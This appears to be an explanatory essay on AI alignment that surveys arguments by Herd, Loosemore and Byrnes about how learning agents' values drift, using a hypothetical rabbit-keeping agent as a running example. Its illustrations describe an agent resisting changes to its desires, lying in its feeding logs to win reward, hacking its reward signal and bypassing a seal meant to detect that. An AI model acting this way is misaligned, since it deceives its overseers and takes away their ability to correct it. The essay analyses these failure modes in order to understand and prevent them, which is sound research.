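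The process that preserves an agent's charity also makes the agent easier to corrupt. If an agent that values heaven can come to value charity, an agent that values fed rabbits can come to value a tidy barn, a simulation of rabbits or the reward signal.

Fixing the goal prevents that spread, but the agent still has to interpret the goal. An agent told to make people happy might begin in conventional ways and later decide that forcing heroin on them would work better. The designers could stop the agent's learning from changing how it interprets the goal, but they would then have to define happiness completely by hand. Herd and colleagues think this is either impossible or too slow to be practical. An instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like" isn't much easier to interpret. They think having the agent obey a carefully defined group of people is moderately promising,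 but a rigid definition of the group might let outsiders trick their way in.

### Many weak motives

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore dismisses scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly almost unavoidably does terrible things, because he considers them logically incoherent. Herd and colleagues quote him asking how an AI could be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet unsophisticated enough to mistake smiley faces for human happiness. They answer that an agent can't fully apply its intelligence to its goals if people have fixed those goals in code.

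Loosemore instead proposes giving motivational value to very many concepts, so that no single concept controls the agent. Herd and colleagues, who aren't certain they have understood him, compare the result to a centre of gravity that barely moves when one concept changes.

For example, the rabbit keeper could have 20 motives of equal weight, including wanting its rabbits to be fed, active and calm. It might then read some neuroscience and decide that "calm" means "sedated". If it wanted only calm rabbits, it would sedate them all. But sedating them would help with one of its 20 motives and hurt several others, because sedated rabbits don't eat or run about.

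This protection is strongest when the motives change independently. If each of the 20 motives typically shifts by 10 points in a random direction, their average shifts by only about 10 ÷ √20 ≈ 2.2 points. But if one discovery shifts them all in the same direction, the average moves by the full 10 points. For example, a keeper that decided simulated animals were real animals might reinterpret all 20 motives at once. Small independent shifts also accumulate, because nothing pulls the average back. After 100 rounds, the average would typically be about 22 points from where it started.

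The design therefore helps most against sudden changes in individual concepts. It doesn't rule out hacking, because a high reward signal could become one of the agent's many motives and outweigh the rest if the signal became strong enough.

### Byrnes's catch-22

Byrnes describes a related problem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*. If an agent's learned values predict reward perfectly, the agent will find a plan to hack its reward extremely attractive and will carry it out. If they don't, the values are by definition misaligned with the reward function, which is called inner misalignment.

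The keeper that learned about fed rabbits first has this fault. It scores a hacked day at 0 when the reward would be 100, and it doesn't hack because of that error.

Byrnes escapes the catch-22 by asking whether an update brings the agent's values closer to the designers' intentions, rather than whether it makes the agent better at predicting reward. He would still want to prevent an update that makes secretly hacking the reward more attractive, even though it would improve the agent's predictions. The practical problem is to block such updates without blocking the ones that teach the agent what its designers want.

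### Why stopping the updates is too crude

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) develops this idea by separating two kinds of learning. Someone can learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without any change in their desires, but if they try a new activity and enjoy it, they gain a desire to do it again. Byrnes thinks that a useful AGI has to keep learning facts, but that its designers might be able to limit how its desires change.

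The simplest limit would be to let reward shape the agent's desires for a while and then stop updating them. This would work well if the agent first learned the desires its designers intended and only later began exploiting flaws in the reward. Statistical models often learn in a similar order, fitting the real pattern in their data before the noise.

Byrnes doubts that desires follow this order. He thinks an agent would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught immediately changes how people react. Both ideas require the agent to understand what others believe, so he sees no reason to assume the honest one is simpler.

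For example, suppose the rabbit keeper's designers send a reward of 1 whenever they are satisfied with its feeding log. They are satisfied with every honest log and with any lie they fail to notice. The keeper has one weight for "the log is honest" and another for "the designers are satisfied". Both start at 0 and change by the same rule as its earlier weights for fed rabbits and the reward signal.

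At first, both weights rise equally after an honest log, but only the weight for satisfaction rises after a successful lie. From the first successful lie, the keeper cares more about satisfying the designers than about honesty, so stopping the updates after that can't leave honesty with the larger weight. Stopping them early would still help somewhat, because if the keeper continued to mix honest logs with successful lies, its weight for honesty would eventually fall towards 0.

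Ending all updates could also make the agent less capable, because it would stop forming new habits based on reward. Byrnes thinks the loss of capability depends on how much the agent relies on habit rather than planning. If the agent needs new desires to work well, he suggests keeping them too weak to override the desires that matter for safety.

### What selective updating would look like

Byrnes thinks human compassion already works partly by selective updating. In his account, a circuit in the brain learns to recognise other people, using innate cues such as faces and voices. It learns only when the senses detect someone nearby, but it can still respond to the thought of an absent person. People can therefore learn compassion from those around them without unlearning it whenever they harm someone far away and suffer no consequences.

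Readers questioned how much this explains. One pointed out that many people in the past lived alongside slaves and felt no compassion for them. Another thought fear of punishment explained more of people's good behaviour than Byrnes allowed. Byrnes replied that he was using human kindness to show that such motives are possible, not to claim they are common.

The rabbit keeper's designers could try something similar by putting a seal on the reward computer and pausing updates to the keeper's values whenever the seal breaks. After one accidental hack, the keeper's weight for the reward signal would stay at 0 instead of rising to 0.1. The keeper would remember the hack but have no desire to repeat it.

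This works only if the seal detects the hack. It is more reliable against accidents than against a keeper that already wants a higher signal, because that keeper would have a reason to bypass the seal.

Pausing updates can also preserve mistakes. Byrnes gives the example of a person whose fear of spiders is strong enough to sustain itself. The thought of a spider triggers the fear, and nothing in the brain corrects it by signaling that garden spiders are harmless. Thousands of harmless encounters may not change the reaction, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

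### What goes wrong with too little shaping

If designers limit updates, an agent's final desires depend more on the order in which it learned things. With the same reward function, freezing the rabbit keeper's values would leave it uninterested in the hack if it had learned about fed rabbits first, but eager for the hack if it had learned about its reward signal at the same time. Byrnes adds that the training environment, or even the random numbers used to start training, could affect which desires an agent keeps.

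Too much shaping at least makes the agent's aims easier to anticipate, because designers can inspect the reward function and ask what would score highly. Byrnes nevertheless considers dependence on the order of learning a minor problem, and worries more about how an agent extends its concepts to new cases.

He gives the example of an AI that wants to be helpful and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some of the usual meanings of "helpful" and conflicts with others. A person would think about the case from several angles and notice how each possibility felt, drawing on their social instincts. An AI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random, or reject every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept of helpfulness with new ones that it doesn't value, and become indifferent.

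Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words such as "flourishing" partly mean "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they consult their own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to extend reliably to unfamiliar cases. An AI with the same concept may not have that sense.

One reader objected that language models such as Claude already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes answered that today's models are basically fine because they imitate human data, and that he expects later systems to work differently.

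Designers could look for a goal too precise to misinterpret. Byrnes knows of none that would stay precise in every future the agent could create, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other dangerous AIs. Researchers disagree about how bad the results of a misinterpreted goal would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a gradual decline or a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes expects blatant failures but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

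### Installing a goal directly

Designers could choose one of the agent's existing concepts and make it the goal, instead of hoping that reward produces the right desire. Byrnes called his 2023 version a "plan for mediocre alignment". The designers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent and give it a very high value. They would then either stop updating the agent's desires, or keep that value from fading and keep any other from becoming comparably strong.

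Herd described a broader family of such methods in "Goals selected from learned knowledge" (2024). He compared them to teaching an alien the meaning of kindness. The alien might draw the wrong lesson from seeing many kind acts, but a teacher who could read its mind could wait until it thought of kindness and then say, "That!" Similarly, designers can select a concept the agent has already learned as its goal, rather than hoping that a series of rewards will create the right one.

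Developers could still select the wrong concept. If they looked for "human flourishing" by recording the agent's activity while it watched a video of someone saying those words, they might instead find "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video". They would also have to act after the agent had learned the concept but before it was able and willing to resist.

Byrnes expects an agent with an installed goal to reject most self-deception, because it would judge the plan by its present values. He compares the agent to a person who loves the moon and therefore wouldn't choose to believe that a paper disc on the ceiling was the moon. A reader replied that judging plans this way can also protect a mistake. Someone who already believed the disc was the moon would judge any correction by its effect on the disc, and might refuse it.

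Motivation drift could return too. To work efficiently, the agent would probably need to learn that certain activities usually advance its goal, and those activities would then gain value. Byrnes hopes that a means would always gain less value than the goal it serves, just as carrying hay settles at a value of 9 when hay in the trough is worth 10. But many means together could still outweigh one goal. The installed concept could also change as the agent learned more, a worry that has made Byrnes more pessimistic about the plan since 2023.

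### When an agent protects its own values

An agent might limit its own updates without help from its designers. It might avoid experiences that would change it, as people avoid cigarettes. Byrnes calls this strategy deliberate incomplete exploration. The agent could also build a successor with different learning code, or give itself a way to inspect and reverse updates.

An agent's motive to protect its current desires helps designers if the agent already wants what they want. A keeper that cares only about its rabbits might stay away from the reward computer because it knows that one accidental hack could change its desires. But a keeper that has learned to prefer goats might avoid experiences that would teach it to care for rabbits. Both keepers are protecting their current desires, and their behaviour may look equally careful.

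Byrnes expects most AGIs to resist changes to their desires, especially if they care about the distant future. He imagines a man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament and is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The man would refuse because the drug would end his work. Byrnes doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older. A reader doubted that this comparison would apply to an AGI far more intelligent than people, because people don't pursue their goals hard enough to protect them consistently.

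In Byrnes's model, an agent's values start out random, so designers need to be able to change them early in training, when they can rely on the agent being too incompetent to interfere. Later, the agent may be able to stop them, so by then it needs to agree with how they update its values. Byrnes calls this transition from relying on incompetence to relying on agreement "terrifying", because the agent may learn to interfere before it learns to agree.

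### Is the dilemma unavoidable?

Byrnes was still describing similar dilemmas in 2026. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers an agent that learns from labels marking things as good or bad. If it keeps learning from them, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops, its earlier lessons will lose their meaning as its understanding changes. Locking in values such as opposition to torture makes an agent more predictable, but may prevent moral progress and leave it fragile when the world changes radically.

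None of this proves that every design must fail. One part of Byrnes's catch-22 is true by definition, because values that don't predict reward perfectly are misaligned with that reward. But those values could still match what the designers want. A keeper would escape the catch-22 if its values predicted unhacked rewards correctly and gave hacked rewards no value. It would be difficult to keep its values that way while it learns.

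The 2018 dilemma also depends on the designs being compared. Herd and colleagues contrast two broad approaches and say the differences between particular schemes are likely to matter. Some of the protections can exist together in people. The same person can keep helping the poor after losing their faith and also avoid cigarettes to prevent addiction. People often fail at both, but that doesn't show that every learning agent must fail.

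A harder problem is deciding how old values should apply to new concepts. If the agent uses reward to decide, it may learn to exploit errors in the reward. If it uses its present values, it may preserve an earlier mistake. A fixed rule may give wrong answers for concepts that its designers never anticipated. Combining these methods could reduce the errors, but a poor combination could produce several at once. One of Byrnes's readers similarly noted that the terms "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" suggest a safe middle, even though an agent can have both problems at the same time.

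Byrnes thinks tools for reading an agent's concepts could help, because they would connect its goals to the designers' intentions more directly than reward does. The designers might then notice that the keeper's concept of "rabbit" had changed before the keeper acted on it. They would still have to decide which changes were improvements.

### Herd's later doubts about human-like agents

In 2018, Herd and colleagues found human-like motivation attractive apart from the risk of hacking. They suggested that most people, given almost unlimited power, would arguably improve others' material lives and prevent disasters such as nuclear war.

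Herd has since written that he no longer thinks making an AGI fairly human-like is enough to align it. He thinks such an AGI probably wouldn't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, he thinks it would lack the social setting that is part of why people behave well. He points to slavery and genocide, where ordinary people have gone along with atrocities out of self-interest, peer pressure or beliefs that protected their view of themselves as good.

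Byrnes also warns against copying human instincts uncritically, because they developed in people with human bodies, growing up in human cultures at human speed. He is less sure that power always corrupts. One side of his written debate with himself cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in that side's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. A few such leaders would show that good values can survive great power, but not that a copied motivation system would reliably produce them.

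Herd's doubts weaken the case for learned goals even if the 2018 account of the believer is correct. Values that survive a change of world view are useful only if they were good to begin with, because the same stability would also preserve bad values.
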